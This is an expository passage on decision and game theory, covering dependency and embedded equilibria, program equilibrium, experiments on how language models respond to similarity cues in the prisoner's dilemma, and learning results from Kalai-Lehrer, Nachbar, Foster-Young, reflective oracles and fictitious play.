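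The two sides can agree on every probability and still disagree about what Ann should choose. In evaluating an action Ann may not take, Lewis holds the twin's choice fixed, while Leslie holds fixed the match between Ann's choice and the twin's. We could learn how often twins' choices match by observing more twins, but not which of these Ann should hold fixed.

Even an evidential theorist would say that Ann needs a good reason to believe Bob's choice will match hers. Suppose she thinks he will match her with probability 0.9, but he is actually tossing a coin. She cooperates, which is the best choice given her belief, and expects 2.7. She earns 1.5 on average, when defecting would have earned her 3. A general resemblance to Bob isn't enough to justify her belief, because two people may share an upbringing and a taste in music and still choose independently. Ann needs evidence that her choice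 reveals something about Bob's that she couldn't already work out from what she knows about them both.

### Dependency equilibrium

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, proposed an equilibrium for players whose beliefs link their choices in this way. A dependency equilibrium is a distribution p over joint actions in which every action that a player takes with positive probability has the highest conditional expected payoff. For the row player, with payoffs h(j, k), this means that for every action j with positive probability and every alternative i,

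Σ_k p(k | j) × h(j, k) ≥ Σ_k p(k | i) × h(i, k)

A correlated equilibrium has the same condition except that p(k | j) appears on both sides. A player who considers disobeying her recommendation therefore keeps the same beliefs about what the other player will do. In a dependency equilibrium, she expects the other player's behaviour to differ if she acts differently. If p gives an action zero probability, the probabilities conditional on that action are undefined, so Spohn's definition takes them as limits along distributions that approach p and give every combination of actions positive probability.

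Suppose there is a 0.99 probability that both prisoners cooperate and a 0.01 probability that both defect. A player who cooperates is then certain to get 3, and one who defects is certain to get 1. These payoffs stay the same as the probability of defection shrinks to zero, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn points out that it is the Pareto-optimal one: no other dependency equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

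Dependency equilibrium permits cooperation but does not require it, because mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. Another is a distribution in which both players cooperate with probability 5/14, both defect with probability 5/14, and each of the two mismatched outcomes has probability 1/7. Whichever action a player takes, the other player matches it with probability 5/7, so cooperating and defecting both have an expected payoff of 15/7, or about 2.14. Portakal (2022) notes in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* that the ordinary Nash equilibria are also dependency equilibria. They are the ones in which the players' actions are statistically independent.

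Spohn defends this kind of reasoning as causal. Causal theorists usually treat a player's choice as an intervention from outside, with no causes of its own, so two players' choices cannot share a cause. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* rejects this assumption because a player's beliefs and desires cause her choice, and they may share a cause with the other player's beliefs and desires. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn uses "reflexive" models, in which an agent takes into account how her own state of mind causes her actions, to argue that causal theorists should take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

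A causal theorist can accept that a common cause explains why twins make the same choice, and still defect. Ann's desires may have the same origin as her twin's, but she can no longer affect that origin by the time she deliberates. Spohn's argument also needs the claim that she should assess the state of mind that leads to her choice, not just the choice itself. Gauthier similarly asked which disposition to have. Both proposals raise the question of why she should still cooperate when the time comes to act.

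### Agents that predict their own actions

Dependency equilibrium does not explain how players come to believe that their choices are correlated. Meulemans and colleagues try to derive such beliefs from learning. An ordinary Bayesian learner has beliefs about its environment and updates them on what it observes. Their "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies the agent's own policy as well as everyone else's, so it also updates on its own actions. If it cooperates, it assigns more probability to universes in which agents like it cooperate, and so considers a similar opponent more likely to cooperate. Within each universe, the players still act independently given the history of play. The correlation comes from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in.

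The agent chooses an embedded best response, which is a policy that maximises its evidential expected payoff over the rest of the game. Two equilibrium concepts follow from this:

- A **subjective embedded equilibrium** is a set of policies and beliefs in which each player's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the actual course of play. The players may still disagree about what would happen if someone acted differently. In the approximate version, the probability that a player gives to any event in the actual course of play may be wrong by at most a small number ε.
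- An **embedded equilibrium** also requires the players to share a method for judging actions that they never take. They know each other's policies, and use one distribution over the universes that are possible given how the policies are related, for example because the players share genes or because a designer has made them run the same program.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium under four conditions:

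- The same game repeats forever, and every player knows its own payoffs and sees all past actions.
- Each player's prior has a grain of truth, so it gives enough weight to the universe that the players are actually in.
- Each player's prior also has a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that it gives positive probability to every possible history, including ones in which the player itself acts out of character.
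- Each player chooses an embedded best response.

Then, for every ε > 0, there is a finite time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the players' policies and beliefs form an approximate equilibrium of this kind for the rest of the game. If the players also have the same beliefs, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

The theorem does not imply that they will cooperate, even if they are identical. In one of the paper's examples, two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the present round, so neither has any reason to build a reputation. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being drawn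 independently from the same range of policies as its own.

With these payoffs, cooperating is better once the probability of facing a copy is above 1/2. If the agents defect at first, each round in which their actions match makes it more likely that they are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect in every round so far. The probability of a copy is then α / (α + (1 − α)m). Suppose α is 0.1 and m halves in each of the first four rounds:

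| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.64 |

The agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round onwards. But if policies that always defect had a prior probability of 0.2, m could never fall below 0.2, and the probability of a copy could never rise above 0.36. The agents would then defect forever. Both outcomes are approximate subjective embedded equilibria, and the prior determines which one the agents reach.

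Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so an agent that favours simple explanations should favour the hypothesis that the other agent is its copy. This argument is reasonable for two programs from the same developer, but less convincing when an agent already knows that its opponent has a different design.

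### When the embedded result becomes the ordinary one

If an agent's beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the others, its own action is no evidence about theirs. P(b | a) then equals P(b), so the evidential formula reduces to the causal one. An embedded best response becomes an ordinary best response, and a subjective embedded equilibrium becomes a subjective Nash equilibrium, in which players choose ordinary best responses to beliefs that actual play never contradicts. In a repeated game where everyone sees all past actions, some ordinary Nash equilibrium then produces the same course of play as the subjective one. Accordingly, agents with α equal to zero defect forever in the example.

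The difference also disappears, for another reason, when agents have to learn how rewards arise as well as how the others behave. An ordinary agent can then consider the possibility that its environment copies its action. It may cooperate because it believes its own cooperation causes the other's, while an embedded agent cooperates because it takes its own cooperation as evidence of the other's. The ordinary agent is wrong about the cause, but it never observes anything that contradicts its belief. Meulemans and colleagues show that in this setting the subjective Nash and subjective embedded equilibria are mathematically the same.

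They also prove that, in this wider setting, any set of deterministic policies forms a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. An agent that expects disaster if it changes its behaviour will never change it, and so will never discover that it was wrong. A belief that two agents are similar can go untested in the same way. Two strangers who each think "the other will cooperate if and only if I do" may cooperate for years without finding out what would have happened if one had defected. Their experience is consistent with the belief but is very weak evidence for it.

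An embedded equilibrium is more demanding because players must judge untried actions by how their policies are actually related. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. This resolves the worry about imaginary similarities, but Lewis's objection remains because a causal theorist would still hold the twin's choice fixed.

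### Programs that read each other

This dispute does not arise if the players can make their choices depend on each other causally. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before choosing an action. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, they earn 3 each. A player who submitted any other program would face a defector and earn at most 1, so neither can gain by switching.

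This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, and a causal theorist can accept it. If Ann changes her program, Bob's program reads a different text and behaves differently as a result. The twin in the prisoner's dilemma cannot respond to Ann in this way.

The program is fragile because an extra space in one copy would make both players defect. Two programs that defect against everyone are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The embedded agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* infer how similar they are from behaviour and their priors, without needing to see each other's code, so they may be wrong.

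### Similarity signals and language models

Exact copies are rare among people but common among AI agents, which often run on the same language model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to information about similarity in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 from the example above. They told each model to maximise its own points, and said that the other agent was independently doing the same and saw the same information. They also told it that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to its own, and defined similarity as how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model made ten decisions at each level.

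Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as Tewolde and colleagues had found before. The scores then affected the models very differently:

| Model | Response to rising similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Never cooperated at 0 per cent; always cooperated from some point between 60 and 80 per cent |
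| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but never at higher scores |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions at every level, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

The models' written reasoning contained both sides of the philosophical debate. GPT-5.4 mini argued that defecting is dominant, so two players who reason the same way will both defect. Most of the others treated the score as a probability and calculated an expected payoff. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasons, and it often found the pursuit of individual payoff but seldom concern for the players' joint payoff. As the score rose, more of the models argued that similar players would reach the same decision. The models seem to have cooperated mainly because they expected to earn more that way.

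The models had to decide what "X per cent similar" meant. If the other agent matches the model's choice with probability s and otherwise does the opposite, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting 3 − 2s, so cooperating is better only if s is above 75 per cent. Most models instead assumed that an agent who did not match them would defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting 1, so s need only be above 50 per cent. The models switched to cooperating at scores between 60 and 80 per cent, which does not clearly favour either reading. The researchers also tried a game in which each player earned 3 extra points whenever the other cooperated. In that game, the threshold is 60 per cent if a mismatched agent does the opposite and 20 per cent if it defects. In this game and another with a larger bonus, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always from scores of between 10 and 30 per cent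 upwards, which fits the lower threshold.

Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. In a symmetric game, all players follow the same strategy, and a player who considers changing hers assumes that each of the others will make the same change with probability b. If b is 0, this is Nash equilibrium, and if b is 1, the players choose whichever shared strategy gives the highest payoff. In the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, any b above 1/2 leaves mutual cooperation as the only equilibrium. For values of b between 0 and 1, some games have no such equilibrium. The researchers offer the concept as a description of how models behave and do not expect to settle whether an ideally rational agent would reason this way.

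Agents can also work out for themselves how similar they are. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents that plan ahead consistently came to cooperate in simple social dilemmas. They attribute this to the agents inferring that their partners behave like them, and describe the result using the concept of embedded equilibrium. A partner's behaviour in the game is better evidence of similarity than a number in a prompt, which may be unrelated to how the partner will choose.

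The models in the similarity experiment often relied on the similarity score even when it was meaningless. When Kundu and colleagues said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified it as noise. Even so, when the random score was 100 per cent, one of these two cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and the other about 67 per cent. Gemma's choices also depended on how the prompt was worded. It cooperated at high similarity, but when the prompt expressed the same scores as differences, it cooperated only if the difference was zero.

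The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models and had them play the game. Mutual defection would earn each model 1 and mutual cooperation 2. The average payoff was 1.73 when the scores were based on how often two models agreed on moral questions. It was 1.02 when they were based on agreement in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, because the models' answers differed so much that the scores were low. When the models instead rated their similarity from each other's answers and explanations on the same exam, they gave higher scores and earned 1.62.

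Higher average earnings do not show that the similarity ratings were accurate. Gemini always cooperated when told that the other agent was 100 per cent similar, while GPT-5.4 mini always defected. If these two models were paired and given that rating, Gemini would earn nothing and GPT-5.4 mini would earn 3.

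## Predicting an opponent who is also learning

A similarity rating is little help against an unfamiliar opponent. A player can instead forecast the opponent's next move from his past ones. But he is forecasting her moves too, so each forecast depends on the other. If two computer programs each simulated the other before choosing, each simulation would contain another simulation, and neither would ever finish.

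### Learning by Bayes' rule

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian learning can resolve this circularity under certain conditions. Their players repeat the same game forever. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees every past action, and has a prior over the strategies the others might be using. A strategy is a rule that assigns probabilities to a player's next action after any history of play. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and always follows the plan with the highest expected discounted payoff. She doesn't need to know the others' payoffs or assume they are rational.

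A player can solve the problem of the moving target by learning about an opponent's strategy instead of his actions. An opponent who learns may act differently in every round, but his prior, his way of updating it and his way of choosing actions stay the same. Together they form one fixed rule, which the player can hope to discover.

For example, suppose the matcher in matching pennies thinks that her opponent either tosses a fair coin every round or alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. She gives alternation a prior probability of one in a million. Each round that fits the pattern doubles the odds of alternation, because a fair coin would fit it only half the time. After 20 such rounds the odds are about even, and after 30 she is 99.9 per cent sure that he alternates. She can then win every round.

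If she had given alternation a probability of zero, no evidence would have changed her mind. The theorem therefore requires a grain of truth, meaning that each player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. (A slightly weaker condition is enough, namely that any event a player considers impossible really has probability zero.) Each player's forecasts of future play then become accurate. Since each player also chooses a best response to her forecasts, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

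The theorem is weaker than its title may suggest. It gives no limit on how long the players will take to approach an equilibrium, and it does not determine which of a repeated game's many equilibria they will approach. The players learn to predict only the play that actually occurs, so they may remain wrong about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

The theorem also assumes the grain of truth without showing that rational players will have one. Each player's real strategy is a best response to her own beliefs, so each player's prior has to include the other's best response. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

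It is easy to find small sets of strategies for which each player's prior contains a grain of truth. Suppose Ann and Bob repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each thinks that the other will cooperate until some round t, or until someone defects, and defect from then on. They are uncertain only about t, which may be infinite. The best response to such a belief is a strategy of the same kind, because a player who expects defection to begin soon should start just before it does. If both priors give every value of t positive probability, both contain a grain of truth, and the players will either cooperate forever or, from some round onwards, defect forever.

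Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that if tit-for-tat were added to this set, the set would no longer contain a best reply to every strategy in it. With a discount factor of 0.6, for example, the best reply to tit-for-tat alternates between defecting and cooperating, and no strategy in the set does that. If the alternating strategy were added, the set would also need a best reply to that strategy.

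### Two Bayesian players in matching pennies

Matching pennies shows what happens when both players learn from priors that lack a grain of truth. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. The matcher begins as if she had already seen one and a half heads and one tail, and the opponent begins as if he had seen one head and one and a half tails. Both care only about the present round. Each forecasts the other's move from the counts so far and plays a best response:

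| Round | Matcher's forecast of heads | Opponent shows | Opponent's forecast of heads | Matcher shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | Heads | 0.40 | Heads |
| 2 | 0.71 | Tails | 0.57 | Heads |
| 3 | 0.56 | Tails | 0.67 | Heads |
| 4 | 0.45 | Tails | 0.73 | Tails |
| 5 | 0.38 | Tails | 0.62 | Tails |
| 6 | 0.33 | Tails | 0.53 | Tails |
| 7 | 0.29 | Heads | 0.47 | Tails |

Both players update correctly and maximise their expected payoff in every round. But each assumes the other plays heads with a fixed probability, although both choose deterministically. The true probability of heads is therefore always 0 or 1, and every forecast in the table is wrong by at least a third. More data will not help, because both priors assign zero probability to the strategies the players are actually using. This is fictitious play, so each player's overall frequency of heads still approaches one half. An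 observer who looked only at the averages might conclude that the players had learned the equilibrium.

A matcher who worked out her opponent's rule could win every round until he worked out hers. If a player forecasts any probability other than 0.5, the best response is to choose one side with certainty, which a good forecaster could predict and exploit. Both players can therefore forecast correctly only if both randomise evenly.

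### Nachbar's result

Better priors may not solve the problem. In papers published in 1997 and 2005, the economist John Nachbar showed that players cannot combine a rich set of learnable strategies with good responses from within that set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his result as four conditions that no set of strategies can meet together in games like matching pennies:

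- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The set is closed under simple changes, so if it includes a strategy, it also includes the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set includes a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a response in the set that is at least nearly the best.

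Matching pennies illustrates why these conditions conflict. Suppose the matcher's beliefs lead her to follow a deterministic strategy S, which belongs to the set. The set then also includes a strategy that shows the opposite of what S would show after any history. If her opponent used it, she would lose every round. But she is supposed to learn to predict every strategy in the set, and once she could predict this one, she would match it and win. This contradiction means that either S is outside the set or the set contains a strategy she cannot learn. The condition about deterministic strategies extends the argument to a matcher who randomises.

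Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds for any players who have a grain of truth, but Nachbar's result makes it less useful as a defence of equilibrium. Players who consider many strategies possible are the most likely to learn about an unfamiliar opponent, but their own best responses tend not to be among those strategies.

### Foster and Young's theorem

Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games no method of learning will let rational players predict each other's behaviour, whatever priors they start with and even if the method uses none.

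The main example is a version of matching pennies in which the players win small prizes instead of money. If both coins show heads, the opponent buys the matcher an ice cream, and if both show tails, he buys her a milk shake. If the coins differ, she buys him a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

Suppose the opponent has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds and tails seems to be next. The matcher forecasts tails, so she shows tails. But if the opponent is also good at forecasting, he expects this and shows heads, which makes her forecast wrong. As in ordinary matching pennies, both can forecast well only if they randomise.

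A strict maximiser randomises only between actions with exactly equal expected payoffs. If matching on heads is worth 1.01 to the matcher instead of 1, for example, she is indifferent only when she forecasts heads with probability exactly 2/4.01, or about 0.49875, instead of 0.5. Foster and Young assume that chance draws each payoff from a continuous range before the game begins, so any particular value has probability zero. Forecasts depend on the history of play, and there are only countably many finite histories, so the probability that any forecast makes her exactly indifferent is also zero.

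The economist James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the present round. Players who care about the future are harder to deal with, because they may accept a loss now in order to gain later. Foster and Young's proof for them has three main steps:

1. Suppose both players forecast accurately for many rounds. The game is nearly zero-sum, and each player can guarantee an average of about zero by tossing a coin, so neither can expect to earn much more than that.
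2. If one player were almost certain to show a particular side, the other would foresee it and expect to win the next round. This would contradict the first step, so both players must randomise in every round of a long stretch.
3. A player who randomises throughout the stretch must be indifferent between showing heads every time and showing tails every time. If the stretch is long enough, raising her payoffs from heads always makes heads more attractive. At most one value can leave her indifferent, and the probability of drawing it is zero.

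The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions in which every equilibrium uses all of them. Before the first round, each payoff shifts by a small random amount and then stays fixed. The players know the distribution of these amounts, but each sees only her own payoffs, which give her no information about her opponent's. Both are perfectly rational, may discount future payoffs at any rate, and base their forecasts only on the actions they observe. For almost every draw of the payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to equilibrium.

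"Never learns to predict" means that the average squared error of a player's forecasts does not fall to zero, so the theorem allows long runs of good forecasts. The published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) describes bad forecasts a positive fraction of the time. This is closer to what the theorem establishes than the abstract of an earlier draft, which described bad forecasts in "almost every time period".

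Foster and Young's theorem is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's because the players in Foster and Young's game lack a grain of truth. When payoffs come from a continuous range, any exact set of payoffs has probability zero, and the strategy of a player with those payoffs may also have probability zero. Harsanyi's idea of private moods does not remove the difficulty, because each player's tastes stay the same from round to round in this game, so a good forecaster ought to be able to discover which side they favour.

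The result depends heavily on exact maximisation. A player willing to give up a thousandth of a point could mix between two nearly equal actions, and the argument from indifference would no longer apply. The result also depends on the game, since small changes to the payoffs in the one-round prisoner's dilemma leave defection dominant and a rational opponent easy to predict. Foster and Young extend a weaker version to all finite games whose payoffs contain normally distributed errors, but only because large errors can occasionally make any game resemble matching pennies. Within these limits, the theorem is still a serious problem for the view that rational agents will learn to predict each other, and better reasoning would not help them because the theorem places no limit on their computing power.

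### Reflective oracles

Computer scientists later found a large set of strategies that does contain a grain of truth, but the players need a device that no ordinary computer can provide. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced this device, the reflective oracle, in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary black box that answers a program's queries. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether some program, given some input, will output 1 with probability greater than p. The program being queried about may itself use the oracle, and may even be the program making the query.

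A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. This seems paradoxical, because a definite yes or no would be false. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering yes or no at random with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5. The rules allow either answer when the true probability equals p exactly, as it does here with p = 0.5.

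The matcher can choose a side in the same way. She asks the oracle whether heads is worth more to her than tails. If one side is better, the oracle's answer is definite and she chooses that side. If they are equally good, the answer is random, so her choice is random too, without her needing a reason to prefer randomising.

Leike and colleagues considered every policy that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out. This set includes all policies that ordinary programs can compute and the best responses to a wide range of priors over the set itself. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle outright, but they showed that at least one is limit-computable. This means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell when a guess is close enough.

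They also found that a grain of truth may not be enough to lead agents to an equilibrium if they do not know what game they are playing. In their example, two agents play matching pennies for a prize of 1 per round. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other agent always shows heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the time. The matcher could win every round by always showing heads. But each agent is almost sure that any change in its behaviour would bring a reward of zero forever, so neither experiments or discovers its mistake. Both priors contain a grain of truth and both agents maximise expected reward, but their play never approaches an equilibrium.

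Agents that explore more can avoid this trap. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. It therefore sometimes tries actions that look bad on average. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents do this, the probability that each is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1, even if they do not know the game. The agents reach equilibrium partly because they do not always maximise their expected payoff. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that two such agents may never learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since defecting forever is also an equilibrium.

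Wyeth and colleagues proved that exact maximisers can also succeed in repeated games with known payoffs. Each player's prior covers every policy in the oracle-based set, which also contains her own best response. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, play then approaches an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future come to choose heads and tails with almost equal probability.

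Wyeth and colleagues avoid Nachbar's conclusion because their set does not meet his condition about deterministic strategies. The set includes a policy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and then takes the action opposite to the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the set is a program on this list, so in at least one round it takes an action that the policy would never take.

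They avoid Foster and Young's conclusion differently. Payoffs in their model cannot be arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle can shift the players' forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This is a legitimate way to avoid the theorem, but it does not help players whose payoffs come from a continuous range.

The most questionable assumption is that all the players use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles are possible, and they can resolve ties differently. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and admit that it is hard to justify, although they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. Like Aumann's common prior, the shared oracle explains how the players' expectations could fit together only by assuming they have something in common from the start.

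The universal agents of Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles. They consider every universe that a computer program could describe. Their Solomonoff prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and each extra bit halves the weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this prior contains a grain of truth, so the agents can make consistent predictions about each other's predictions at every level. The agents approach the embedded equilibria described earlier instead of ordinary Nash equilibria. Computing their beliefs exactly would again require an oracle, so they are an ideal for real systems to approximate.

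### Language models as Bayesian players

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) argues that existing language models can reach equilibrium without an oracle or special training. A "reasonably reasoning" agent must update its beliefs about the other players by Bayes' rule, and its plans must eventually become nearly optimal given those beliefs, at least along the course that play actually takes.

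Kang doubts that language models maximise expected payoff exactly, because they generate words partly at random and their choices do not always match the probabilities they output. He therefore models them as agents that draw one strategy for the opponent from a finite list, according to their current beliefs, and play a best response to it. This is close to Thompson sampling. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from responding to one sampled strategy instead of all of them is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. For an agent that is 90 per cent sure of one strategy and gives another the remaining 10 per cent, the expected loss is at most 0.18. At 99 per cent, the limit is about 0.02.

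Kang's main theorem is that if all the agents meet both conditions and learn to predict the course of play, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. For agents that sample, he assumes that each agent's list includes the strategy its opponent is using, and that experience eventually singles out that strategy or others that call for the same response. He also assumes that the agents carry out the plans they select.

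The theorem usefully extends Kalai and Lehrer's to agents who maximise only approximately, but it assumes that the opponent's strategy is on the agent's list of possible strategies, which Nachbar showed to be difficult to ensure. An opponent who keeps sampling and planning is following a complicated strategy, which may not be on a short list of simple ones. Kang supports the assumption of Bayesian updating with research on how language models learn from examples in a prompt. That research mostly concerns stable tasks, and evidence of Bayesian updating would not show that the list includes the right strategy.

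Kang also excludes a class of games that includes matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. He follows the economist Thomas Norman, who showed in 2022 that players can avoid Nachbar's conflict in many games because they need to predict and respond well only along the actual course of play. The conflict remains in the excluded games. Kang's theorem therefore does not counter Foster and Young's result, which concerns this kind of game.

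His simulations test something narrower than the theorem. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, played five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about price promotions. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, and there were 20 matches for each game and method. Kang compared three methods:

- The model chose an action directly, with its usual reasoning switched off.
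- The model predicted the opponent's next action and then chose its own.
- The model picked the opponent's strategy from a list, and the system then simulated several possible replies and chose the one that earned the most.

The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium, with the range across the five games. The rows for any equilibrium count both one-round equilibria and a particular cooperative pattern. The other rows count only that pattern.

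| | Direct choice | Predict, then act | Pick a strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any equilibrium, payoffs known** | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Cooperative pattern, payoffs known** | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| **Any equilibrium, payoffs learned** | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| **Cooperative pattern, payoffs learned** | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

Scores for reaching any equilibrium are easy to achieve, since both mutual defection and mutual cooperation count as success in the prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative pattern is a harder test, and success on it clearly depended on planning ahead. But in those trials the prompt described the pattern and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it. The model therefore only had to recognise the strategy, while the planning came from the simulated comparison of replies. When the model chose directly, the same information did not help it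 cooperate.

The simulations therefore show that a language model with a planning procedure can keep to a cooperative pattern once it has good reason to expect one, but not that independently built models would form accurate expectations of each other. Both players were copies of one model and used the same method, so each probably had something close to the other's behaviour on its list. Two companies' pricing agents, with different lists and ways of planning, might not have such a close match.

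## Learning that cycles or becomes chaotic

Many learners are simpler than the Bayesian players of the last section. They increasingly choose actions that have brought them high payoffs, without modelling their opponents. When every player learns this way, play settles at a Nash equilibrium in some games, but in others it circles the equilibrium, moves away from it or becomes chaotic.

### Fictitious play and Shapley's game

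A player using fictitious play responds to the opponent's past frequencies: if the opponent has chosen action b in n(b) of the first t rounds, the player now chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_b [ n(b) / t ] × u(a, b)

George Brown proposed the rule, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that its frequencies converge in two-player zero-sum games. As Berger recounts, K. Miyasawa proved the same in 1961 for all games with two players and two actions each. But convergence can be very slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, by Daskalakis and Pan, disproved this with n-action games in which the error may shrink only in proportion to 1/t^(1/n) if ties between actions are broken unfavourably. With ten actions, halving the error would then take about a thousand times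 as many rounds.

With three actions each, fictitious play may not converge at all. Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, gave this example in 1964:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Suppose they start with Top and Left. The column player sees Top and moves to Right. Once Right is the column player's most frequent action, the row player moves to Bottom. The column player then moves to Centre, the row player to Middle, the column player to Left, and the row player back to Top.

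A player changes action only when the opponent's new action has been played more often than each of the old ones, so the runs get longer as the counts grow. If players keep their current action when two are equally good, the first nine runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 rounds. Eventually, each run is about 1.466 times as long as the one before. By the time it ends, each run then makes up nearly a third of all the rounds so far, so the frequencies never settle.

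Shapley thought that a counterexample needed elements of both coordination and competition. He proved that fictitious play fails to converge in a whole class of similar games, whatever the rule for breaking ties. The starting point does matter. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, found that random mixed strategies in the first round led to equilibrium about a third of the time in a representative game, so the title overstates the result.

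Both players earn more in the cycle than they would at the equilibrium. In each round of the cycle, one player or the other earns 1, whereas at the equilibrium they would earn only 2/3 between them. Each player's average payoff eventually moves between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 1/3 at the equilibrium.

### Circling in matching pennies

A player using fictitious play can switch abruptly from one action to another. Replicator dynamics describe a more gradual learner, who changes the probability x_i of action i at the rate

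dx_i/dt = x_i × (expected payoff of action i − average expected payoff)

Biologists use this equation to model the share of a population that follows each strategy. It also describes a simple form of reinforcement learning when each adjustment is very small.

In matching pennies, let x be the matcher's probability of heads and y the opponent's. Heads pays the matcher 2y − 1 and tails pays 1 − 2y. Putting these into the equation, and doing the same for the opponent, gives

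dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

The matcher shows more heads whenever y is above 0.5, and the opponent shows fewer whenever x is above 0.5. To see where this leads, take the quantity H = x(1 − x)y(1 − y). The rate of change of its logarithm is

(1 − 2x)/[x(1 − x)] × dx/dt + (1 − 2y)/[y(1 − y)] × dy/dt

= 2(1 − 2x)(2y − 1) + 2(1 − 2y)(1 − 2x) = 0

So H never changes. It is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/16, so players who start anywhere else can never reach the equilibrium. If they start with x = 0.5 and y = 0.7, H is 0.0525. The matcher's probability of heads rises to 0.7 as the opponent's falls to 0.5. The opponent's then falls to 0.3, the matcher's later falls to 0.3 too, and both return to their starting values.

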